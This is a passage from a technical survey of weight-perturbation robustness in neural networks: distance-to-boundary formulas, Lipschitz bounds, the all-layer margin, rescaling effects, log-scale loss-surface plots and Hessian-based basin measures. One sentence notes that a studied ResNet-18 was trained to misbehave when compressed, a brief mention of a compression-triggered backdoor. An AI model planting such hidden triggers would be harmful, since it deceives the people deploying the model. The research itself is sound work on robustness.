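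Step 3 works because any other solution equals $\Delta W^*$ plus a matrix $Q$ with $Qz = 0$, which has no effect on the output. $Q$ is orthogonal to $\Delta W^*$, so the squared norm of the sum is $\|\Delta W^*\|^2 + \|Q\|^2$, which is smallest when $Q$ is zero.

For several inputs at once, $z$ becomes a matrix $R$ with one column per input, and the solution is $\Delta W^* = \Delta R^{\dagger}$, where $R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse to non-square matrices. This solution can flip one prediction while keeping the other inputs' logits fixed, which takes a larger weight change when the inputs have similar features. Suppose two inputs have feature vectors 10 degrees apart. To change the output for one and preserve it for the other, the weight change can use only the component of the first vector perpendicular to the second. That component is $\sin 10° = 0.17$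 of the first vector's length, so the weight change must be 5.8 times as large as for the first input alone.

The theorem assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, because otherwise step 2 has no definite answer. LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor, is invertible. ReLU is invertible only where its inputs are positive. Pooling layers, which replace a patch of values with its maximum or average, are not invertible. For these, Evans and Tanner pick one of the values that could have produced the target, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the minimum. The same limitation applies when a layer has more neurons than the network has classes, because many values of $W_N z$ can then produce the same logits.

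Prescribing the logits is a further restriction, because a flip requires only that the margin reach zero, and other logits might achieve this with a smaller weight change. The target in step 1 is the best one in the last layer, where the formula reduces to $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}\|z\|)$, but it may not be the best in earlier layers.

Evans and Tanner tested the theorem on a five-layer LeakyReLU network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For one point, they computed the theoretical minimum change to each layer's parameters needed to flip the predicted class. They then searched for such a change by training each layer alone towards the runner-up class, with a penalty on the size of the change. The table gives the size of the change and the resulting margin for two penalty strengths.

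| Layer | Theoretical minimum | Size, penalty 100 | Margin | Size, penalty 1 | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 5.29 | 0.566 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 1.53 | 0.654 | −15.17 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.80 | 0.264 | −4.25 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 | −0.32 | 0.195 | −4.93 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 | −0.40 | 0.406 | −14.17 |

Every flip took a larger change than the theoretical minimum. In layers 4 and 5, the search found flips at 0.110 and 0.112, slightly past the boundary. With a penalty of 200, it stopped just short of the boundary, at 0.090 and 0.091, with margins of 0.76 and 0.73. Interpolating between the two runs gives a margin of zero at 0.104 and 0.105, the theoretical values.

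The evidence for the first three layers is weaker. Flips occurred there only with the weak penalty, at 1.3 to 3.3 times the theoretical minimum. In layer 2, if the margin kept falling at the rate seen between penalties 200 and 100, it would reach zero at about 0.17. That is less than the theoretical 0.198, which is possible because the theorem covers only one prescribed set of logits.

### A bound that covers all layers

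Rounding and hardware faults usually affect many layers at once. No closed formula exists for that case, but allowing more layers to change can never increase the distance, because a change confined to one layer remains available. A first-order estimate shows how much the distance may shrink. If $d_i$ is the distance for layer $i$ alone, the margin falls by $\gamma/d_i$ per unit of change in that layer. These rates combine like the sides of a right triangle, so

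$$\frac{1}{d^2} \approx \sum_i \frac{1}{d_i^2}$$

For the five theoretical minima in the table, this gives 0.062, about 60% of the smallest single-layer distance.

Evans and Tanner's second theorem gives a lower bound that holds for any architecture. It is the weight version of the guarantee for input changes, with $L$ now the Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights. A flip requires

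$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

so the distance is at least $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$.

The last layer attains this bound. Its logits are $Wz$, so a unit change in $W$ moves them by at most $\|z\|$. This gives $L = \|z\|$ and a bound of $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}\|z\|)$, which equals the distance derived above. A change to $W$ along $z$ moves the logits as far as the Lipschitz constant allows, and splitting it equally between the two classes, with opposite signs, gives the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

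An earlier layer attains the bound only if the direction that the later layers amplify most is the one that lowers the correct class's score and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. In a ten-layer linear network, Evans and Tanner found that the changes needed were larger than the bound for every layer but followed a similar trend across layers.

### A pruned image classifier

Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Evans and Tanner pruned a ResNet-18 by increasing amounts and tracked its prediction on one CIFAR-10 image. The margin before pruning was 2.55. They estimated the Lipschitz constant for the weights at about 564, using power iteration on the Jacobian. The guaranteed distance to the decision boundary is therefore $2.55/(\sqrt{2}\times 564)$, or about 0.003.

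| Weights pruned | Size of the change | Largest possible drop in margin | Margin after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The prediction flipped when the size of the change was between 0.073 and 0.091, which is 23 to 29 times the guaranteed distance. Most of this gap probably arises because the bound allows for the most harmful of millions of directions, whereas pruning selects weights by magnitude, regardless of their effect on this image. The margin fell by 1.32 at 16% pruning and by 5.38 at 17%, about 2% and 7% of the drops that the bound allows at those levels. The bound may also be loose for a worst-case change, since the direction that moves the logits most need not be the one that lowers the margin most.

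A large change to the last layer's weights can leave the margin almost unchanged. Low-rank compression splits a weight matrix into directions and removes the weakest. The margin changes only if the removed part responds to the image's features and affects the difference between the two leading classes. Evans and Tanner compressed the last layer of a ResNet-18 and examined an image with a margin of 19.24. Removing the weakest of the layer's ten directions lowered the margin by 4.34, and removing two more had almost no further effect.

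The distance of 0.003 in the pruning result is an estimate rather than a proven value, because the constant of 564 is the Jacobian norm at the original weights only. Evans and Tanner had also trained the network to misbehave when compressed, so the sudden drop between 16% and 17% is a poor guide to ordinary networks, which might tolerate far more pruning.

Evans and Tanner also applied both methods to Phi-2, a language model with 32 transformer blocks. Since its later layers are not invertible, they replaced the inverse in step 2 with a linear approximation based on the Jacobian. By this estimate, compression could reduce the rank of the weight matrices from 2,560 to about 1,900 before any output changed on the examples they examined, compared with about 2,100 by the Lipschitz bound. The linear version also indicated that later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones. Evans and Tanner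 treat it as a tool for comparing sensitivities, not as a certificate.

### When each weight has its own limit

Rounding limits how far each weight can move rather than the total length of the change. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) and *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) therefore measure a change by the largest movement $\varepsilon$ of any single weight.

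For the last layer, Tsai and colleagues show that changing each weight by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin $\gamma$ by at most $2\varepsilon\|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The distance to the boundary, measured by the largest change to any single weight, is therefore $\gamma/(2\|z\|_1)$. With the same margin of 4 and a feature vector of Euclidean length 10, changing each weight by 0.02 is enough to flip the prediction if 100 features each equal 1, but the change must be 0.2 if one feature equals 10 and the rest are zero. The Euclidean distance is 0.283 in both cases. Tiny coordinated weight changes can thus more easily flip the prediction of a network that spreads its features over many neurons.

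For a hidden layer, their bound multiplies four quantities:

- the limit $\varepsilon$,
- the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs,
- a norm for each later hidden layer,
- the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer.

When every layer changes, the bounds add up the contributions of all layers, with each contribution computed as if changes in earlier layers had made that layer's inputs as large as possible. The bounds contain a product of layer norms, so the overestimate compounds with depth, as it does for input changes. Evans and Tanner call them far less precise than their exact formula.

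Even a loose bound can help in training. Tsai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with penalties based on their bound and on the layer norms. They attacked the weights with changes of increasing size and plotted accuracy against size. The area under this curve was about twice as large as for a network with ordinary training. When they rounded the weights to 2 bits, the penalised network lost about a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one.

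Weng and colleagues compute a separate certificate for each input instead of using a general formula. For a trial value of $\varepsilon$, they

1. bound the range of numbers that can enter each neuron,
2. enclose each ReLU between two straight lines over that range,
3. combine these lines into a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on each rival's.

If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, no change within the limit can flip the prediction, and the method tries a larger $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. It repeats this until it has narrowed down the largest value it can certify. This value is a lower bound on the true distance, because the straight lines allow outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. When several layers change, the method uses a simple range for each neuron instead, because the changes in one layer multiply those in the next.

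### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, disturb the hidden activations and leave the weights alone. At each layer they add a vector $\delta_i$, multiplied by the length of the layer's input:

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|$$

The all-layer margin of an input is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}$ that makes the network misclassify it.

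The factor $\|h_{i-1}\|$ links this measure to weight changes. A weight change $\Delta W_i$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta W_i h_{i-1}$, whose norm is at most $\|\Delta W_i\| \|h_{i-1}\|$, so it has the same effect as some disturbance $\delta_i$ that is no larger than $\Delta W_i$. Conversely, the weight change $\delta_i h_{i-1}^T/\|h_{i-1}\|$ reproduces any given $\delta_i$ and has the same size. The all-layer margin therefore equals the parameter-space distance in a fully connected network with disturbances only where weights multiply their inputs. The equality fails for convolutional layers, which reuse weights at many positions in an image.

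Wei and Ma give a lower bound for networks with smooth activation functions. To first order, and up to a constant factor, the all-layer margin is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\kappa_i s_i)^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is the length of the input to layer $i$, and $\kappa_i$ is the norm of the Jacobian from that layer's output to the logits. Their rigorous version adds terms for how quickly these Jacobians change. The bound measures the sensitivity of the later layers on the actual input, so it avoids the product of layer norms in Tsai and colleagues' bounds.

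To explain generalisation, they proved that a network which fits its training data with large all-layer margins has a low test error, provided that its layers aren't too complex. They also trained networks to increase this margin. On CIFAR-10, this reduced a WideResNet's test error from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when a fifth of the training labels were randomised. These results concern accuracy on new data and don't show how well the networks tolerate weight noise.

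The exact all-layer margin is hard to compute. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, approximated it by gradient ascent on the loss and used it in a competition to predict test error. Measures scored higher if they carried more information about the error, and the all-layer margin scored 24.36 on one task and 0.32 on another. Part of this difference may come from the approximation, since gradient ascent may find a disturbance that causes an error without finding the smallest one.

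### The distance depends on how the weights are written

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue that most measures of flatness cannot, as they stand, explain generalisation.

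If the second of these layers is the last one, its feature vector becomes ten times as long while the margin stays the same. The last-layer distance in the earlier example therefore shrinks from 0.283 to 0.0283, and the distance for the layer before it grows tenfold. If both distances started at 0.283, the first-order estimate for changing both layers together falls from 0.200 to 0.028.

The curvature changes as well. After rescaling, a small step in the last layer has the same effect as a step ten times as long had before. The gradient for that layer grows tenfold, and the second derivatives grow a hundredfold. For the layer before it, they shrink by the same factors. For a general factor $\alpha$, Dinh and colleagues write the new Hessian as

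$$H' = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix} H \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix}$$

If the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, we can choose $\alpha$ to make the largest curvature as large as we like without changing the function the network computes.

Basin volume also fails to distinguish between minima. Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected region in which the loss stays within a fixed amount of its minimum has infinite volume, which makes all minima equally flat by this measure. The proof starts with a small box around the trained weights in which the loss is nearly constant. Rescaling moves this box elsewhere in parameter space without changing the loss inside it. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can increase the box's volume without limit. If the numbers are equal, the volume stays the same, but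 infinitely many non-overlapping copies of the box fit into the region.

Comparisons between layers have the same problem. In the five-layer test, the first layer had a distance of 0.421 and the second 0.198, but this doesn't show that the first is more robust. LeakyReLU allows the same rescaling as ReLU, so dividing the first layer by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 would change the distances to 0.042 and 1.98 without changing the network's outputs.

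Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, allows even more freedom to rescale weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that it cancels any scaling of the layer before it, so the next layer needs no compensation. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, so the distances of 0.003 and 0.073 to 0.091 mean little without the size of its weights.

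The all-layer margin also changes under rescaling, as it must if it equals the parameter-space distance. Wei and Ma's training algorithm removes this dependence by multiplying each disturbance by the length of the layer's output instead of its input. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) removes it for curvature by taking the smallest Hessian trace that any rescaling can produce.

Whether rescaling matters in practice depends on the noise. Noise proportional to the size of the weights, such as the multiplicative errors of analog chips, flips the same predictions as before the rescaling, as it did when all the weights of the cat–dog–horse classifier doubled. But the rescaled last layer is ten times easier to disturb with noise of a fixed size. Distance in parameter space becomes informative once it is divided by the size of the noise that will affect those weights.

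## Loss surfaces drawn on a logarithmic scale

A loss-surface plot shows how the loss changes across a region of parameter space. With a logarithmic vertical axis, it also shows roughly how fast the margins shrink on the way to the decision boundary.

### Choosing and scaling the directions

A network can have billions of weights, but a surface plot has room for only two directions. To draw one, a researcher picks a centre $\theta^*$, usually the trained weights, and two direction vectors $\delta$ and $\eta$ with one entry per weight. The height of the surface is

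$$f(\alpha, \beta) = L(\theta^* + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each grid point is a complete network with its own weights, so each requires a pass over the dataset. A grid of 51 by 51 points takes 2,601 passes. A line plot uses a single direction, which may be the straight line between two trained networks.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, draw both directions at random from a Gaussian and then rescale them filter by filter. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. If $d_i$ is the part of the direction that belongs to filter $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the filter itself, filter normalisation replaces

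$$d_i \leftarrow \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

Scaling the directions with the weights cancels the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against flatness measures, because the network at each grid point still computes the same function after the rescaling.

Filter normalisation also scales each step to the size of the filter, so a step of $\alpha = 0.15$ changes every filter by 15% of its length. The multiplicative errors of an analog chip with $\sigma = 0.15$ change each filter by about the same amount, so a filter-normalised plot suits that kind of noise. For noise of a fixed absolute size, the unscaled directions are relevant.

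Comparing networks along unscaled directions can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 or 8,192 images, then plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in the wider valley when they trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, but the large-batch solution did when they added it. Yet the small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases, at 7.37% against 11.07% without weight decay and 6.00% against 10.19% with it.

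The apparent width depended on the size of the weights. Smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often. With batch normalisation, the size of the weights doesn't affect the output, but a step of fixed length disturbs small weights more. When Li and colleagues switched to filter-normalised directions, the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper in both cases, in line with their higher test error. They judged sharpness by eye, and the differences were subtle.

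Papers that cite this method do not all scale the directions in the same way. *Mind the Gap* (2025), on networks of logic gates, follows Li and colleagues' procedure but divides each whole direction by its length, so the rescaling problem can still affect the plot. *ConquerNet* (2026) keeps the filter-wise scaling and uses the same two random directions for both of the networks it compares.

### What the logarithm reveals

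For a two-class classifier with margin $\gamma$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\gamma})$. When the margin is large, $e^{-\gamma}$ is tiny, and $\ln(1+u)$ is close to $u$ for small $u$, so

$$\ell \approx e^{-\gamma}, \qquad \ln \ell \approx -\gamma$$

On a logarithmic axis, the depth of a confidently correct example is its margin, and the slope is the rate at which the margin falls. On a base-10 axis, each factor of ten in the loss corresponds to 2.3 logits of margin. At the decision boundary, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

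Suppose an example has a margin of 10 that falls by 2 for each unit step. The last column gives the loss after multiplying all logits by 10.

| Step | Margin | Loss | Log of loss | Loss, logits × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.00005 | −10.00 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0025 | −6.00 | $9 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| 3 | 4 | 0.018 | −4.01 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| 4 | 2 | 0.13 | −2.06 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
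| 5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.37 | 0.69 |
| 6 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.75 | 20 |

On a linear plot, the third column looks flat until about step 4, then rises sharply. At step 3 the loss is still less than 1% of its value at step 6, although the margin has already fallen by more than half. On a log plot, the curve rises by an almost constant 2 per step, then more slowly near the boundary, because the loss of a misclassified example grows only linearly. The flat stretch and sharp rise on the linear plot therefore come from the loss function, since the network's margin falls steadily throughout.

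Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the floor flatter and the wall steeper on a linear plot, but the prediction still flips at step 5. On a log plot, the starting depth becomes 100 and the slope becomes 20, so their ratio, which is the distance to the boundary, is still 5.

A deep point can lie very close to a boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves this for changes to the input. For any chosen thresholds, some classifier has a point whose margin and local Lipschitz constant are above their thresholds and whose loss is below its threshold. For example, a margin of $10\cos(ks)$ equals 10 at $s = 0$ for every $k$, but it reaches zero at $s = \pi/(2k)$, which gets arbitrarily close to $s = 0$ as $k$ grows.

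The accuracy of the straight-line estimate depends on which weights change. If only the last layer changes, the correct class's lead over each other class is exactly linear in the step. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so it falls faster if a different class becomes the runner-up along the way. Extending the initial slope can therefore overestimate the distance to the decision boundary but never underestimate it. If earlier layers change, the margin can curve either way.

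Additional classes also affect the loss at the boundary. If $m_j$ is the correct class's lead over rival $j$, the loss is $\ln(1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j})$. A loss below $\ln 2$ still guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. But the loss at the boundary can be anywhere from $\ln 2$ to $\ln K$, the value when all $K$ classes tie. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $\ln K$ is 11.8.

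### ResNet-56 with and without skip connections

The best-known loss surfaces on a logarithmic axis are Li and colleagues' pair for ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. One network has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and the other doesn't. With them, the surface is a smooth bowl. Without them, it is a rugged landscape of peaks and pits. They trained pairs of three depths on CIFAR-10:

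| Layers | Training loss, with skips | Training loss, without | Test error, with skips | Test error, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 7.37% | 8.18% |
| 56 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 5.89% | 10.83% |
| 110 | 0.002 | 0.258 | 5.79% | 16.44% |

The logarithmic scale makes the gap between the two 56-layer minima visible. The gap spans nearly a fifth of a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 10, but would span only half a percent of a linear axis from 0 to 4.

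Taking the logarithm preserves the order of heights, so each pit in the rugged surface is also a pit on a linear scale. But it changes curvature. The bowl $s^2$ becomes $2\ln|s|$, which curves downwards on both sides of the minimum, so a log surface doesn't reliably show whether the loss is convex. Li and colleagues used contour plots to compare their other networks, and contour lines have the same shape on either scale.

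In those plots, the 20-layer network without skip connections has a mostly convex centre. At 56 layers, the plot has large regions where the downhill direction does not point towards the minimum, and at 110 layers the loss is steep in every direction shown. With skip connections, the contour at a loss of 0.1 has nearly the same width and shape at 20 and 110 layers. Adding filters to each layer also smoothed the surface and widened the minimum.

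Li and colleagues suggest that some deep networks are hard to train because training may start outside the convex region of the loss surface. Random initial weights typically give a loss below 2.5. In the well-behaved networks, the convex region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In the deep networks without skip connections, the region ends at a lower loss and may not include the starting point. Li and colleagues couldn't train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

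They also report that flatter-looking minima had lower test error. But the 110-layer comparison is weak evidence for a link between flatness and generalisation, because the network without skip connections misclassified 8.7% of its training images. About half of its test error therefore reflects a failure to fit the training data. The experiment also did not measure how any of these networks respond to weight noise.

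### Averages and the smallest margins

The loss surface for a whole dataset shows the average loss, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. If 999 of 1,000 examples have a margin of 10 and one has a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.00036, and its logarithm is −7.9. The resulting depth of 7.9 matches neither the typical margin nor the smallest one, and the example with a margin of 1 accounts for 87% of the loss.

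More generally, suppose all $N$ examples are confidently correct and the smallest margin is $\gamma_{\min}$. The average of $e^{-\gamma}$ is at most $e^{-\gamma_{\min}}$ and at least $1/N$ of that, so

$$\gamma_{\min} \;\le\; -\ln L \;\le\; \gamma_{\min} + \ln N$$

up to the error in the approximation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $\ln N$ is 10.8, so the depth of the surface leaves considerable doubt even about the smallest margin.

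The slope has the same problem, since it is an average of the rates at which the margins fall, weighted by each example's loss. If the 999 strong margins fall by 2 per step and the weak one does not change, the log plot starts with a slope of only 0.25, so the surface looks eight times flatter than it does for a typical example.

Misclassified examples distort the average even more, because each has a loss of at least $\ln 2$. In Li and colleagues' 56-layer network without skip connections, the 0.7% of training images that were misclassified contributed at least 0.0049 to the training loss of 0.024, or a fifth of it. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) states more generally that when losses are very unequal, a few exceptionally large ones dominate both the average landscape and its variance.

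An average loss of $\ln 2$ therefore does not mark the point where predictions flip, which is visible only in plots of accuracy or individual margins. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of metric changes the shape of the surface for large language models. Scoring each answer as right or wrong produced a flat-bottomed basin, while benchmarks based on the likelihood of the answer produced a smooth curve. Margins that shrink steadily without reaching zero would produce this combination, though Chen and colleagues argue that thresholding alone doesn't explain the basin. Inside the basin, the model's wording often changed while its final answer stayed correct.

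### Numerical floors and spikes

A loss of exactly zero has no logarithm, and rounding produces such zeros while the true loss is still positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1 + e^{-\gamma}$ rounds to 1 once the margin $\gamma$ exceeds about 16.6, so taking its logarithm directly gives a loss of zero. In 64-bit arithmetic this happens at a margin of about 36.7.

Real networks reach such margins. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026, *Beyond Quadratic Loss*) studied sudden jumps in the loss during training with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. At a low-loss point of one small transformer, the average margin was 17.1, with each margin weighted by its contribution to the loss. They added $10^{-12}$ to the loss before taking logarithms of their training curves, to keep the result finite.

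A constant like this sets a floor on a log plot. With $10^{-12}$, the plot cannot show margins above 27.6. In the worked example with logits multiplied by 10, the plot would be level from step 0 to about step 3.6, even though the margin falls from 100 to 27.6 over that distance. A flat bottom on a log surface is therefore weak evidence that the loss itself is flat, unless it lies well above the floor.

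On a logarithmic scale, a smooth minimum with zero loss looks like a bottomless spike. For example, the logarithm of the loss $s^2$ falls to minus infinity at $s = 0$. If the loss is $0.001 + s^2$ instead, the bottom of the curve is rounded over a width of about 0.03 on each side. The apparent sharpness therefore depends on how much loss remains at the minimum.

Plotting both the loss and the distance from the minimum on logarithmic scales avoids this confusion. On these log-log axes, once the minimum loss is subtracted, growth as $|s|^n$ becomes a straight line of slope $n$, so a quadratic bowl has slope 2. Exponential growth, such as that caused by a steadily falling margin, is a straight line when only the loss is on a log scale, but it curves upwards on log-log axes.

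### Directions that random slices miss

The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its loss has a second derivative of 1,000 in ten directions and zero in the rest. Along a typical random unit direction, the second derivative is about 0.01, which is 100,000 times smaller than in the ten sharp directions, so a plot along two random directions would look flat.

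Plotting more random directions does little to reveal dangerous ones. When Chen and colleagues tested language models, different random directions produced nearly identical curves, and none showed the sudden collapse in the worst direction. Similar random slices show what most directions look like, but a few others may still be dangerous.

Random slices can also misrepresent the type of point at their centre. At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, but *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) shows that random projections generally hide this because they average over the two kinds of curvature. In one example in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), only about 0.5% of 10,000 random projections revealed the saddle, and most of the others looked like a minimum. *ConquerNet* reports at least three local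 minima for its baseline network and one for its own method, but a dip on a two-dimensional slice need not be a minimum in the full parameter space.

Both works on saddles recommend plotting along eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions it scales without rotating. *Landscaper* (2026), a software tool for analysing loss landscapes, has plotted surfaces along the two eigenvectors with the largest curvature. *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (2026) measures changes in the loss within a larger set of top eigenvectors, and justifies this only where the loss is close to quadratic. Plots along top eigenvectors deliberately show the sharp directions, so they overstate the effect of random weight noise, while random slices understate the worst case.

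Random directions are useless for plotting the path that training takes. According to Li and colleagues, the expected cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.0008 for a million weights, so a random axis captures almost none of the movement. They instead used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation, two of which captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths.

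### Loss that is not quadratic near the minimum

The second-order approximation can fail long before the weights reach the boundary. In the worked example, extrapolating from the gradient and curvature at step 0 gives a loss of 0.0028 at step 5, but the true loss is 0.69, about 250 times as large. The curvature at step 0 is tiny because it is proportional to the probability of error. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the whole Hessian of the cross-entropy shrinks to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, provided that the derivatives of the logits stay bounded.

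They also explain what happens further out. At a minimum along some direction, a step either way must make some margins fall while others rise. Take two examples with margins $10 - 2s$ and $10 + 2s$. Their average loss is approximately $e^{-10}\cosh(2s)$, which is quadratic near zero. By $|s| = 1$ the example with the falling margin dominates, and the loss climbs exponentially. With many examples, Tang and colleagues approximate the rates at which the margins fall by a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The rise in the loss, relative to its value at the minimum, is then

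$$e^{(\sigma_a s)^2/2} - 1$$

On log-log axes, the slope of this curve starts at 2. It reaches 2.5 at a distance of about $1/\sigma_a$, 4.6 at twice that distance and 9.1 at three times that distance. Tang and colleagues call the inner part the core and the steep part the wall. Beyond the wall, the slope decreases because the loss on examples that have crossed the boundary grows only linearly.

Six small networks, with about 54,000 to 9.8 million weights, all had a core, a wall and a flatter outer part in slices along the gradient as Adam rescales it. The average slope of the wall ranged from 6.5 to 10.9. At a slope of 10.9, doubling the distance multiplies the added loss by about 1,900, compared with 4 for a quadratic. In the network with that slope, a typical training update was long enough to reach the wall. Walls this steep may be less common in ordinary training, because the slices were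 taken at points just before jumps in the loss and the two CIFAR-10 networks had only 200 training images.

Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the opposite departure from a quadratic in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*. They trained three image classifiers by plain gradient descent until the weights oscillated around a minimum, and found that the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic along the gradient. Over a larger range, one classifier's loss had a small sharp well inside a large flat one, both along the gradient and along a random direction. They call this a multiscale structure.

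They trace it to differences between training examples, using a toy network with a single weight $w$. For an input of size $x$, its loss is $x^2w^2$ up to $|w| = 1/x$ and stays at 1 beyond that. A large input therefore produces a narrow, sharp well and a small input a wide, shallow one. With inputs of 1, 10 and 100, the average loss contains three nested wells:

| Range of $\lvert w\rvert$ | Coefficient of $w^2$ | Loss at outer edge |
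| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.01 | 3,367 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 34 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

If the inputs instead cover a continuous range of sizes, the separate wells merge into one curve that flattens gradually.

Both groups studied a VGG11-type network on CIFAR-10, but they used different optimisers and directions. The distance from the minimum may also explain part of the disagreement. In Tang and colleagues' slices, loss growth slows once examples cross the boundary, and in Ma and colleagues' toy network, each example stops adding loss beyond a certain point. But both groups found that, along the directions they studied, the quadratic approximation holds only very close to the minimum. A Hessian computed at the trained weights may therefore be a poor guide to the damage from weight noise that extends beyond that region.

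## Measuring the width and shape of a basin

A basin can be wide in one direction and narrow in another, so any single measure of its size depends on how the widths are combined, as well as on the threshold and the dataset. The quadratic approximation gives simple formulas for the width in each direction and for the overall size, but it holds only close to the minimum.

### Radii and volume from the Hessian

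Suppose the trained weights are at a minimum, and let $T$ be the largest acceptable rise in the loss. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the loss rises by $\lambda s^2/2$ at distance $s$. Setting this equal to $T$ gives the basin's radius in that direction:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{2T}{\lambda}}$$

The basin is then an ellipsoid with the eigenvectors as its axes. With $d$ parameters, its volume is

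$$V = V_d \prod_{i=1}^{d} \sqrt{\frac{2T}{\lambda_i}} = \frac{V_d\,(2T)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the determinant $\det H$ is the product of the eigenvalues.

If even one eigenvalue is zero, the basin's radius in that direction is infinite, and so is its volume, however narrow the basin is in other directions. Deep networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a few large eigenvalues and a bulk close to zero.

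Some of these directions really are flat. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that their handwritten digit dataset never used some pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the loss. Other directions only look flat at the minimum. A loss of $s^4$, where $s$ is the distance from the minimum, has zero curvature at $s = 0$ but reaches 0.1 at $s = 0.56$.

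A weight penalty can limit how far the basin extends in flat directions. Adding $c\|\theta\|^2/2$ to the loss raises every eigenvalue by $c$, so if none was negative before, no radius can exceed $\sqrt{2T/c}$. For $T = 0.1$ and $c = 0.0001$, that limit is about 45. This is better than leaving out the flat directions, because volumes with different numbers of dimensions aren't comparable.

### The radius in a random direction

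Because the curvature along a random direction averages $\operatorname{tr} H/d$, the loss at distance $r$ has typically risen by $r^2 \operatorname{tr} H/(2d)$. It reaches the threshold at

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2Td}{\operatorname{tr} H}}$$

For a network with a million parameters, a trace of 1,000, a largest eigenvalue of 100 and a threshold of 0.1, the radius is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ in a random direction and $\sqrt{0.002} \approx 0.045$ in the sharpest one, about 316 times smaller. A random step of length 14 changes a typical weight by only 0.014.

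How much the radius varies between random directions depends on the spread of the eigenvalues. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the variance of the curvature is $2/(d+2)$ times the variance of the eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues in the example equal 100 and the rest are zero, the standard deviation of the curvature is 45% of its mean. Most random directions then have a radius within about 25% of 14, so a few directions are enough to estimate the typical radius.

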